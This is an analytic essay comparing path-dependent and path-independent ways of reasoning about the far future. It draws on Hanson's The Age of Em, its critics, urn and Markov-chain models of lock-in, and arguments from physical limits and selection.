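# Path-dependent and path-independent approaches to the long-term future

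## What path dependence means and why it matters for the far future

A process is path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on what happens along the way. Social scientists use the idea to explain why some technologies and institutions persist when others would have worked equally well. For people who want to improve the far future, it raises the question of where to start. Someone who cares about the next million years could begin by studying the main transition of the next century. Or they could reason directly about where civilisation ends up, on the grounds that the transition's effects will have faded long before then or that nobody can foresee them.

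The economist Robin Hanson encountered this disagreement among readers of his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. More than 150 people commented on drafts, and Hanson lists their most common complaints in a closing chapter, *Finale*. Some readers accepted his social analysis but were disappointed that he covered only the next great era and not those that may follow. They cared mainly about the long-term future, and they rejected his argument that understanding the em era is a good first step towards understanding later ones.

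The terms "path-dependent" and "path-independent" usually describe processes or effects, and few people on either side use them as names for camps. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), for instance, the philosopher William MacAskill uses "path dependence" for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. The camps are also not cleanly divided. Even Hanson sometimes reasons directly from the physical limits on growth to the very distant future.

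### The basic terms

In the book's first chapter, *Start*, Hanson explains that engineers would make an em by scanning one person's brain to record its cells' features and connections, then building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model were good enough, it would respond to inputs much as the original person did, so one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful work. Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century and bring about the next transition, which, like those brought by farming and industry, would replace one era's way of life and rate of growth with another's.

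An endpoint is the state, or range of states, in which civilisation settles in the very long run. It can include change, so a civilisation that swings forever between boom and bust reaches an endpoint once the pattern of swings settles. An action's effects wash out if they fade until the far future is the same as it would have been without the action.

Lock-in is close to the opposite of path dependence. MacAskill takes his definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On this definition, an event locks in a feature of the world if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how that feature would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. For example, if one country's victory in a struggle for global dominance narrows the kinds of government the world could ever have, that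 is lock-in even though governments keep changing. The definition has no sharp threshold, as MacAskill concedes in the Forethought essay, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable".

The political scientist Paul Pierson distinguishes two senses of path dependence in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones somehow. In the narrow sense, which he prefers, each step along a path makes the path harder to leave. Neither sense quite fits the far future. The broad one includes events whose effects last only ten years, and the narrow one leaves out events that matter because they provoke a lasting reaction in the opposite direction.

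*Path Dependence*, by the social scientist Scott Page (2006), draws a distinction that is more useful here. History can affect what happens in a given period without affecting the long-run distribution of what happens. Page illustrates this with the westward expansion of the United States, supposing that politicians of the 1840s were right to think it unstoppable. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike at Sutter's Mill. *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, by the economic historian Paul David, reserves the term "path dependence" for processes whose long-run distribution depends on their own history, which is the sense that matters over a million years.

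### Claims about the world, research and action

Arguments over whether to study the next transition often conflate three claims, each of which can be true even if the other two are false. The first is that different routes lead to different outcomes. The second is that studying the route is the best way to learn about the outcome. The third is that people should try to influence which route is taken.

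Path dependence gives little reason to study the path if nobody can foresee it. Suppose that the character of civilisation in a million years depends on which of a dozen small firms builds the first brain emulation, and that luck will decide which one does. The far future is then highly path-dependent, but a scholar who spends a career studying the transition to brain emulations will learn almost nothing about what civilisation will eventually be like, because nobody can predict which firm will win.

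Path-dependent processes may often be hard to predict. Pierson reproduces the economist Brian Arthur's list of the characteristics of self-reinforcing processes, which begins with unpredictability: early events have large effects and are partly random, so an observer cannot tell in advance which end state will come about. Self-reinforcement can therefore make early steps both important and hard to use as evidence, though David notes that path-dependent models differ a good deal in how predictable they are. Whether a particular transition is foreseeable is a separate question, and some of Hanson's readers criticized him on that point. Many doubted that anyone can estimate the social consequences of a technology decades ahead. Others thought it impossible to foresee the behaviour of creatures much smarter than ourselves, a view that Hanson rejects in *Finale*.

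Research can also be useful where steering isn't possible. Hanson's own thesis is about understanding the em era. In the chapter *Choices*, he grants that for people who care about the very distant future, the em era matters mainly through its influence on later eras, but he treats that influence as beyond the book's scope. When an interviewer for The World Transformed asked what people should do about the coming of ems, he answered "Studying what is likely to happen" and advised them to diversify their assets against a sudden fall in wages. This advice is about preparing for the em era rather than steering it. Proof that the era's effects fade over time would therefore not refute his thesis. We could still learn about later eras by studying the em era if, for example, the same competitive pressures operate in both.

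Trying to influence the far future does not always require a detailed forecast of it. Someone can have good reason to work on preventing human extinction without any idea of what a society of brain emulations would be like, provided they think a future with human descendants is better than whatever would replace it.

### A Pólya urn

Two simple models make the claim about the world more precise. The first, called a Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeat this forever. Each draw makes later draws of that colour more likely.

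The mathematician Cécile Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, gives a short proof of where the share of red balls ends up. Take a particular sequence of *n* draws containing *r* reds. Multiplying the probabilities draw by draw gives

*r*! (*n* − *r*)! / (*n* + 1)!

and any other order of the same draws gives the same product. There are *n*! / (*r*! (*n* − *r*)!) such orders, so the total probability of drawing *r* reds is 1/(*n* + 1). That number does not contain *r*. Every possible count of reds is equally likely, and as *n* grows the distribution of the share of red becomes uniform between 0 and 1. Any single run settles down to some share. Before the first draw, though, an observer who knows the rule perfectly has no reason to expect a final share near 10% rather than one near 90%.

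If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. Mailler states a more general result which implies that, from this start, the final share of red follows a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and variance *ab*/((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)). The first draw therefore raises the mean from 1/2 to 2/3 and reduces the variance by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

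Later draws matter less. On average, a fraction 2/(*n* + 2) of the original variance remains after *n* draws, so the second draw removes a sixth of the original variance and the tenth only about 1.5%. After a hundred draws, about 2% is left. Lock-in in the urn is therefore gradual. The first draw shifts the odds more than any other, but it rules out no final share. MacAskill guesses in the Forethought essay that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which is about the same fraction that the first draw removes in the urn.

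Writers disagree, at least verbally, over whether sequence matters in the urn. Pierson calls it crucial because early draws strongly affect the final mix. Page points out that three reds followed by a black leave the urn in the same condition as a black followed by three reds, and he coins the term "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") for processes in which past events matter but their order does not. Both are right, because anyone who wants to change the final mix should act early, while later draws can still respond, but predicting it from a late stage only requires counting the balls. Under Page's stricter definition, the urn is not path-dependent. It is path-dependent in the sense that matters for the far future, since different draws lead to different endpoints, but it cannot serve as a model for the claim that the order in which technologies arrive makes a difference.

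A second process shows the difference between evidence about the outcome and influence over it. Suppose we pick a hidden number θ at random between 0 and 1, then at each step add a red ball with probability θ and a black ball otherwise. Mailler sets out the classic result that this process produces every sequence of colours with the same probability as the Pólya urn. In both, if the first ball added is red, the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Deliberately putting an extra red ball in at the start has the same effect in the Pólya urn, but it has no long-run effect in the second process, because θ already fixes the final share and one extra ball becomes a negligible fraction of the total.

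So an early step can be excellent evidence about the end without causing it, and nobody could tell the two processes apart by watching the balls. A historian who finds that early events correlated with later outcomes has the same difficulty, and needs further reason to think that changing the events would have changed the outcomes.

### A two-state chain

Suppose instead that the world is either mostly free or mostly despotic each century, and that it stays in the same state the next century with probability 0.9. The chance that it is free a century from now is then 0.9 if it starts free and 0.1 if it starts despotic. The gap between these chances, 0.8, measures how much the starting state still matters. Each further century multiplies the gap by 0.8 again, because nine-tenths of it carries over and one-tenth reverses (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). After *n* centuries the gap is 0.8 to the power *n*.

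After ten centuries, a world that began free has about a 55% chance of being free, against about 45% for a world that began despotic, a gap of roughly 0.11. After fifty centuries the gap is about 0.000014. A reformer who tipped the world into freedom at the start would have done a great deal of good for several hundred years but would have had almost no effect on the far future.

Making the states stickier delays this result but does not prevent it. If the chance of keeping the current state is 0.999 per century, 90% of the starting state's influence remains after five thousand years, about the length of written history. After a million years, roughly two parts in a billion remain. To preserve even half of the influence for that long, the chance of a switch would have to be below about one in 29,000 per century. An institution's survival for two thousand years is very little evidence that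 its chance of collapse per century is anywhere near that low.

The chain illustrates the Ergodic Theorem, a general result that Page thinks students of history have neglected. The theorem applies to a process with a finite number of states in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. If those probabilities stay the same over time, and it is possible, however unlikely, to get from any state to any other, then the process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Anyone who holds that history matters in the long run has to say which of these conditions fails. The probabilities may change. The number of possible states may be infinite, or so large that the process would take extremely long to settle. Or some moves may be impossible to reverse.

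Irreversibility alone does not make the final outcome depend on the path. If only one state has no exit, and every other state can lead to it, the world ends up there whichever path it takes, though the time of arrival varies. Lasting differences require at least two states where the world, once in either, cannot reach the other.

### Which model history resembles

The dispute about the far future is partly about whether history is more like the urn or the chain. Early accidents persist in the urn because each new event matters less than the one before, whereas in the chain, events in any century are equally able to undo the effects of earlier ones.

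Small changes to a rule can turn a path-dependent process into a path-independent one, so self-reinforcement alone does not determine which kind a process is. Page alters the urn so that each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the opposite colour. An excess of red then leads to more black, and the share of red tends to one half in every run. He suggests politics may sometimes work this way, when one side's victories motivate the other. Mailler reports that, for a broad class of replacement rules, the final mix is the same whether the urn begins with one ball of each colour or with a million red balls and one black.

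Empires, religions and ruling classes have come and gone, which seems to support path independence. If they keep doing so at the same rate, the effects of what we do about the next transition will probably fade. But MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that the rate may fall. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then drops into a slot.

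If the chance of a switch in the two-state chain still starts at 10% in the first century but halves every century after that, the starting state's influence shrinks by factors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on. The product of these factors levels off at about 0.65, so nearly two-thirds of the influence lasts for ever. When the chance stayed at 10%, practically all of the influence was gone after fifty centuries, even though the two worlds looked equally changeable at the outset.

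Some features of civilisation could also be more path-dependent than others. Technology may be path-independent. If a civilisation lasts long enough to reach technological maturity, where it has found nearly every useful technology that physics allows, it may have much the same machines whichever it invented first. Who owns the machines, and what the owners want from them, could still depend on the civilisation's earlier history.

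## The case for studying the next great transition first

If the long-run outcome could depend on what happens between now and then, it is natural to start by studying the next great change. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes, in about 150,000 words, the society that would follow the change he thinks most likely, the arrival of cheap brain emulations. He spends most of the book showing that social science can describe such a society in useful detail. He says much less about whether the description helps anyone understand later eras, which is where he differs from readers who care about the far future.

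### One assumption, worked through field by field

Hanson assumes that engineers can build ems cheaply, copy them, and run them faster or slower than a human brain. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond limited tweaks, and that other forms of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Ems therefore keep human minds, so he can apply what economists, sociologists and psychologists already know about people.

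He then asks what the standard view in each field predicts for a world with ems. As he explains in the *Introduction* and opening chapters, he starts with physics and electrical engineering, where theory is strongest, goes on to economics and business, and finishes with sociology and psychology. He tries not to be contrarian except in his choice of question.

The distances within em cities are an example. Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. A conversation feels natural if the delay is shorter than the speakers' reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second for humans. For a typical em it is about a ten-thousandth of a second, enough time for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Ems who want to meet in virtual reality therefore need their hardware within about 15 kilometres of each other, which is one reason to expect them to crowd into a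 few dense cities.

Hanson expects wages to fall because ems can be copied. Today a firm that wants another first-rate lawyer has to outbid its rivals. If it could copy one instead, the supply of such lawyers would grow until their pay barely covered the cost of the computers running them. Hanson compares this to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. He estimates that once ems made from about a thousand different humans compete for jobs, with about a thousand useful mental tweaks available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He also expects low wages to give ems values closer to a farmer's than to ours, because people in poor nations today tend to value tradition, religion and hard work more than people in rich ones do.

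The wage argument holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson states both conditions in a passage that Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, quoted on Econlib. Caplan called the book's genre "hard social science fiction" because Hanson tries to respect the known laws of social science as hard science fiction respects physics.

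Hanson combines these results into a baseline scenario. When he has to settle a detail, he picks the most likely value or one simple enough to allow further analysis, so he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He wants to know what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. In another passage that Caplan quotes, he explains that we can't usefully discuss which way to push the future without some idea of where it would go if we didn't push. He adds that we shouldn't overestimate our ability to push.

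Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and trace the consequences. Hanson does some of this himself. Ems require fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells, and the kind of transition depends on which is ready last. If computers are last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning is last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming. If cell models are last, he expects a breakthrough in modelling to produce a narrow transition that takes people by surprise.

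In the baseline scenario, billions or perhaps trillions of ems live in a few hot, dense cities, where computer racks fill about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Most are copies of about a thousand very productive humans. All the copies of one human form a "clan", which advises its members and is legally liable for what they do. Ems work for at least half of their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist, but they live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or pain. Short-lived copies do much of the work, and after finishing a task of a few hours they either end or retire to a far slower speed. Ordinary humans live away from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist.

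Hanson doesn't expect all of this to be right. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, interviewer Andy Fitch cites Hanson's odds of a completely accurate forecast as less than one in a thousand, and treats *The Age of Em* as a model of serious futurism rather than a prophecy. In the book, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. That is a reasonable standard for this kind of work. Musgrave (2017), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* points out that businesses and governments already pay for rough estimates of the near future, such as the US intelligence community's *Global Trends* reports, and argues that the right amount of effort for such thinking is well above zero.

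### The pattern of growth eras

Hanson expects a new era partly because of a pattern in the old ones. He divides the human past into three eras of fairly steady growth, and his figures for them in the chapter *Modes* suggest rough values for a fourth.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Size of a typical community |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 20 to 50 |
| Farming | about 1,000 years | 500 to 2,000 |
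| Industry | about 15 years | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a few weeks or months | about a trillion |

Community size has roughly squared from one era to the next. The economy doubled about seven to ten times in each era, and each transition took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

We can reproduce the growth forecast from these numbers. The change from foraging to farming multiplied the growth rate by 250, and the change from farming to industry multiplied it by about 67. If the next change multiplies it by a factor in that range, the doubling time would fall from today's 15 years to between three and twelve weeks. Seven to ten doublings at that pace would take between five months and a little over two years. Hanson roughly estimates that the next era will last a year or two and begin sometime in the next century or so, after a changeover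 that takes about five years.

He also suggests a mechanism. Perhaps societies grow by whichever available method spreads innovations fastest, and a faster method becomes feasible only once growth in the previous era has brought the economy to a certain size. Foragers may have needed dense and reliable sources of food before they could settle, and farmers may have needed a detailed division of labour before networks of specialists could exchange ideas as the early scientific societies did.

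A separate argument gives a similar growth rate. Factories today could produce their own mass in machinery in roughly one to three months. Labour normally holds growth back, because people take decades to raise and train. In an em economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital, so the whole economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

Hanson calls the predictions he draws from this historical pattern "fantastic" and says they rest on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points". Three eras contain only two jumps in growth, and the second was much smaller than the first. If the next jump shrank in the same proportion, the growth rate would rise 18-fold, the economy would double about every ten months, and the next era would last six to eight years. The number of doublings per era is also uncertain. Hanson's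 blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* puts the industrial era so far at 160 to 240 years. At 15 years each, that makes 11 to 16 doublings, more than the seven to ten he counts in the book. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which fits poorly with steady doubling, although a sudden jump could still follow.

Hanson later made a more cautious version of the argument, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He expects the transition within the next few centuries and thinks it would last about a decade. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, perhaps as ems or in "more alien forms". The growth pattern is at best evidence that some transition is coming. It is not evidence for ems over other technologies that could make labour cheap to produce.

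Caplan rejects the forecast in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*. Even if ems arrive, he puts the odds that they would make the world economy double every month at one in a million. He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of land or key resources. Hanson replies that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that obstacles probably did delay those eras but people eventually overcame them. Caplan responds that monthly doubling would require people to overcome a series of obstacles, each sooner than the last.

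Caplan's concern about obstacles is reasonable, since nobody has seen a large economy obtain land, permits and raw materials anywhere near this fast. But odds of one in a million are hard to justify when growth has already jumped by large factors at least twice. The exact rate also matters less to Hanson's project than readers of the debate might think. If bottlenecks slowed the em economy to one doubling a year, an era of seven to ten doublings would last seven to ten years, and people would have more reason to study it.

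### Whether two years deserve a book

According to *Finale*, "Who cares?" was probably the most common complaint about Hanson's drafts, counting the people who declined to read them. The growth argument seems to strengthen this complaint, since it implies that the em era will end almost as soon as it starts.

Two years is a long time at em speeds, though. Ten billion ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten trillion subjective years in a single calendar year. Hanson's figures for past births total 120 to 220 billion. If those people lived 30 years on average, all human experience so far comes to about four to seven trillion years. Even a fairly small em population could exceed that within a year.

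This gives people who count ems' lives equally with ours a strong reason to care about the era for its own sake. Caplan does not count them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports that Caplan's main worry about an early draft was its neglect of humans, because Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. Caplan repeated the complaint in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, observing that the book contains almost nothing about biological people. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, given that humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

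Caplan also argues that the speed of em life puts those humans in danger. Even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, he puts the yearly risk at about 40%, because so many generations pass in one human year. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year, or one every ten subjective years if ems run at a thousand times human speed. With generations of 25 subjective years, the risk would be about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson hopes ems will leave human property alone because they rely on the same legal and financial institutions. In reply to Caplan, he calls this a "reasonable hope" and not a guarantee, and he says that even if humans survive the era, he can say little about what might happen afterwards.

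The era's shortness is therefore a reason to study it in advance. Humans who didn't think about how to protect themselves until it began would have a year or two to do so, while ems would have centuries to plan. But this reason rests on concern for people alive during the transition, so someone who wants to know about the next billion years would need a different reason to study it.

### The era after ems

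Hanson argues for studying the em era first because he thinks it is a good first step towards understanding later eras. The long-term readers in *Finale* did not accept this reason. He concedes in *Choices* that the book does not address the em era's influence on later ages, but several things he has written are relevant to that question.

If each era creates the conditions for the next, the em era would determine when its successor could begin and perhaps what kind of society would follow. A historian in 1700 who wanted to foresee the world of 2000 would have done well to ask what factories might do, even without knowing anything about computers. This is a sensible reason to start with the next era, but the growth pattern that supports it also suggests that later eras could be very short. If growth jumped again by a factor of 67 to 250, an economy that doubled every month would then double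 every three to eleven hours, and an era of seven to ten doublings would last between one and five days. Hanson mentions that doubling times could fall to hours, though he thinks such trends must eventually stop. Unless these trends stopped soon after the em era, someone who understood ems perfectly would still have an unknown number of further eras to work out.

Hanson also thinks the em era would begin to resemble the distant future. He expects both ems and our distant descendants to be poorer than we are, better adapted to their circumstances and more divided into separate cultures. A detailed study of ems might therefore show what life is like under those conditions. But he bases his expectations about the distant future on physical limits and competition, without mentioning ems, so the em scenario illustrates his view of that future more than it supports it.

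Hanson's objection to skipping ahead is partly psychological. In a 2008 blog post, *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, he argued that people think about the distant future abstractly and with too much confidence. The book connects this to construal level theory, a psychological theory that animals evolved an abstract and a concrete mode of thought. Hanson suggests that in humans the abstract mode serves more to impress others than to make good decisions. *Choices* cites a survey in which people judging possible futures for 2050 cared most about whether future people would be warm and moral, and very little about wealth, disease, freedom or crime. Hanson fills the em world with detail partly to resist this tendency, and hopes his scenario will read more like a history text or a business casebook than a science fiction film.

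The advice is good for anyone who describes the far future in terms of "flourishing" or "domination" without describing daily life, but it does not show that the em era is a better subject than the distant future. The survey asked about 2050, which is earlier than the date by which Hanson expects ems, so the same bias should affect thinking about ems. Adding detail can also mislead, because each detail makes a scenario less likely to be true while often making it feel more convincing.

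In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson tries to see one era further. He notices that two connected innovations, one in calculating and one in communicating, appeared roughly in the middle of each past era and slowly became important. Foragers developed reasoning and language. Farmers developed writing about 5,000 years ago and mathematics textbooks about 4,000 years ago. Industrial societies developed the telegraph about 180 years ago and the digital computer about 70 years ago, long after people first described the idea of a computer. None of these innovations changed the growth rate at the time, but it is hard to imagine farming without language, industry without writing and mathematics, or ems without digital computers.

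So the em era may produce its own pair of innovations that makes a further era possible. Hanson's first candidate is a better language for expressing brain states, which would let ems share thoughts directly and use extra hardware to help with them. His second is something like combinatorial prediction markets, in which traders bet on combinations of events, so that prices show how the chance of one event depends on another. He calls this crude speculation from a rough pattern in three data points. He also says that nobody knows when reasoning and language evolved within the two million years of foraging. This weakens the evidence further, because it leaves only two eras in which anyone can check whether the innovations came near the middle.

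The post gives some idea of how useful the first step is. Studying ems helped Hanson suggest candidates, because a language of brain states only makes sense for beings who can read and edit their own brain states. But he predicted that some such pair would appear by comparing past eras, which he could have done without writing the book. We can't infer from either candidate what the inhabitants of the following era would want or who would be in charge.

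### When minds stop being human

In his *Book review*, the blogger Peter McCluskey says he thinks Hanson's book is too conservative to deal with longer-term prospects, when more unusual intelligent beings may dominate. Hanson can use ordinary economics and psychology because ems are copies of people and are hard to redesign. Once someone learns to redesign them, or builds a mind from scratch, much of what we know about human workers and friendships may no longer apply.

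McCluskey still sees a case for studying Hanson's scenario first. He considers a variation in which engineers emulate bonobos and tweak them until they become more intelligent than humans. He thinks this would be harder to analyse, so it probably makes more sense to understand the human case first, as a physicist might study a pendulum without friction before adding friction. That is a good way to begin an inquiry, even for someone who gives Hanson's scenario much less than an even chance of happening, as McCluskey thinks we perhaps should. But it is useful only if we can later add what makes the harder cases different. McCluskey also complains that Hanson treats superintelligent software as unlikely without saying what to do about a modest probability of a huge risk.

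The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suspects that ems would not stay human for long. Hanson reports in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems came next, but disagrees with him about how likely this is and how good the result would be. Alexander places the em world on a spectrum between the present economy and one without people, where automated companies trade with each other forever. Each step away from the present economy increases efficiency by removing something human. Employers would suppress ems' interest in sex, then use the equivalent of stimulants to stop their minds wandering, until the ems were little more than machine parts. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between an em world that made full use of such tweaks and an economy without people.

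This is an argument for path independence. If competition removes whatever is inefficient, it matters little whether the process starts with ems or with some other kind of AI. The em era would then be a temporary stage before an outcome we can already foresee, and we would learn nothing about the long run by studying how ems fall in love.

Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful human traits are at work. Our habits and mental abilities exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it usually makes more sense to repair and adapt them than to start from scratch. Breaks raise productivity whether or not workers are well motivated. People can notice problems when their minds wander that they would miss while focused, and those who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job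 and writes long essays in his spare time, is just the kind of person employers in an em economy would want to copy as he is.

This is a good answer for the early em era, and Hanson applies it only to that era. Engineers who understand brains poorly would be unwise to remove parts that seem idle. But Hanson says in the same reply that he isn't offering long-term assurances, and the argument gets weaker as engineers learn more. If they learned what a wandering mind contributes, they could try to supply the same benefit more cheaply. How long human traits survive depends on how difficult brains are to redesign, and Hanson meant his assumption about that only for the period his book covers.

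### Who the first ems are

Caplan doubts that Hanson's method works even within the em era. When Hanson asked him, in *My Questions For Bryan*, to rank the book against what other professors of social science would have produced, Caplan answered that simple standard theories are "not enough to even get started". He says everything depends on which people become ems, which no standard theory settles. Humans would make the first choices, and Hanson records in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan thinks neither most humans nor the law would regard ems as people. The owners of the first ems could therefore choose whichever brains they liked and do as they pleased with the copies. Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics with little personal life and keep them as slaves. If so, he wrote on Econlib (2016), at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. He put the book at the 20th percentile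 for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts it makes.

Hanson read the literature on the economics of slavery and found no support for the claim that all ems would be slaves, let alone that they would lack human personalities. He argues that owners would gain little from enslaving ems, because a free em's wages would barely exceed the cost of running it. He also argues that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work, whereas ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan replies that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built a bomb quickly.

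One successful weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy, and Hanson has the better argument about profits. But Caplan has found an assumption that matters for the far future. He treats the first scans like the early draws from a Pólya urn, which influence everything that follows, while Hanson mostly expects competition to correct early choices. Hanson thinks most ems will soon be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, whoever the first ems are. He allows that the first people scanned and the first cities to host ems would have an advantage, but the wages, working hours and values in his baseline hardly depend on which people and cities come first.

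So although Hanson wants to study the path, he describes the em era largely by assuming that the path into it makes little difference. But if competition can erase the effects of early choices within a year or two, it might erase the effects of the em era just as thoroughly, and we could ask directly what competition favours in the end. If it can't, then much about the em era depends on decisions that standard theory doesn't predict. His best reply is that competition settles some things, such as wages, and leaves others open, such as which clans own the cities. In that case, the parts of the em era that he can forecast most confidently are the least likely to affect what comes later.

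## The case for reasoning directly to the endpoint

The distant future can sometimes be easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position one hour into her journey may be very hard to predict, even though we can predict that she will have reached her destination after five. If civilisation's endpoint is likewise easier to predict than its path, someone who cares about the next million years can leave the study of the era of brain emulations to others and ask where history ends up.

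The traveller's destination is predictable because she wants to reach a particular place and will correct wrong turns. Civilisation has no such plan, so anyone who reasons directly to the endpoint has to identify something else that would make different paths lead to the same outcome. The main candidates are the limits of physics, natural selection among our descendants, and moral reflection.

### What a long-lived civilisation can build

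Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like travelling between stars or copying a mind, not a particular machine for doing so.

If the conjecture is true, today's research priorities affect when each capability arrives but not whether it does. Bostrom gives two reasons why neglected capabilities would still arrive. Researchers may reach them by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

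Suppose that in any century there is a 1% chance that someone stumbles on a certain technology while working on something else. The chance that it stays undiscovered for a thousand centuries is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. But this assumes that the chance of discovery doesn't fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the technology has about a 98% chance of never appearing, however long research goes on.

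Bostrom allows that some capabilities might stay out of reach however hard people try, and that people might never get round to developing some technologies that they could have. Research might also stop altogether, because humanity goes extinct or a powerful government forbids it. Unless that happens, these failures are more likely to rule out a particular machine than a broad capability, because people can usually reach a broad capability in several ways.

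The conjecture also means that we can study part of the endpoint now. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. If we showed in this way that a probe could travel between stars, we would learn something about the far future without knowing who would launch it or when.

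Bostrom cautions that having a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. He says the results of obtaining every capability may depend on laws, cultures, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. For example, one civilisation that can rewrite a mind's desires may forbid the practice, while another may require it of every worker.

### Why growth has to stop

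In the *Limits* section of *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that rapid economic growth must end fairly soon by the standards of cosmology. He writes that if growth continued at the last century's rates for a million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, which seems physically impossible.

The figure of 10³⁰⁰⁰ is far too small. Hanson's own doubling time for the industrial economy is 15 years, which gives about 66,700 doublings in a million years and a factor of about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ fits an income that doubles once a century, the case he considers in a blog post, *This is the Dream Time*. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since growth by either factor is impossible. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) correctly calculates that 15-year doublings would give a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. The Center on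 Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes this passage.

At that pace, the economy would need to draw the equivalent of today's world output from each atom in the galaxy within about 3,500 years. If ems doubled the economy every month, it would reach the same point in under twenty years, by which time light would have travelled only as far as the nearest stars. Spreading through space would not sustain such growth for long, because the volume that colonists can have reached grows at most with the cube of the time since they left. After a million years of expansion at a steady speed, doubling that volume would take another 260,000 years.

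A sceptic can reply that value could grow without more atoms, because people might keep finding better ways to arrange the ones they have, for example in richer virtual worlds. Hanson accepts that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but he argues that creatures like us would gain less and less from the extra detail. He concedes that someone could create beings who cared enormously about refinements that take billions of years to discover, but he sees little reason to expect it. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), who also study the limits to value, assume that nothing travels faster than light, that thermodynamic limits are unavoidable, and that every being with values has a brain that obeys the laws of physics.

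Those assumptions are reasonable, and they make the case against endless exponential growth very strong. But the argument doesn't establish how high the limit is. It is equally sound whether the final economy is a thousand times the size of ours or 10⁵⁰ times.

We can learn something about life at the endpoint by reasoning directly to it. Hanson expects that for the vast majority of future history, innovation will be too slow to notice. He also expects cultures to fragment, because a signal from a distant galaxy might take a billion years to arrive, while a local fashion in music lasts ten years. We can predict this without knowing who settled the galaxies, provided that no central authority holds them all to one culture.

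### Selection among our descendants

Hanson thinks natural selection will determine how most people live once growth slows. In *This is the Dream Time* he points out that income per person has risen only because total income has grown faster than population. People in rich nations now have fewer children, but some groups there, such as the Hutterites and Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy, and income per person will fall to near subsistence. Hanson thinks our descendants will be basically happy even then.

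The argument assumes only that people differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave, that they pass those differences on, and that nobody stops the process. Given enough time, even a tiny difference can determine which group makes up most of the population. If one person in a million belongs to a group that grows 1% a year faster than everyone else, that group will make up half the population after about 1,400 years. Over a million years, an advantage of 0.0014% a year would be enough.

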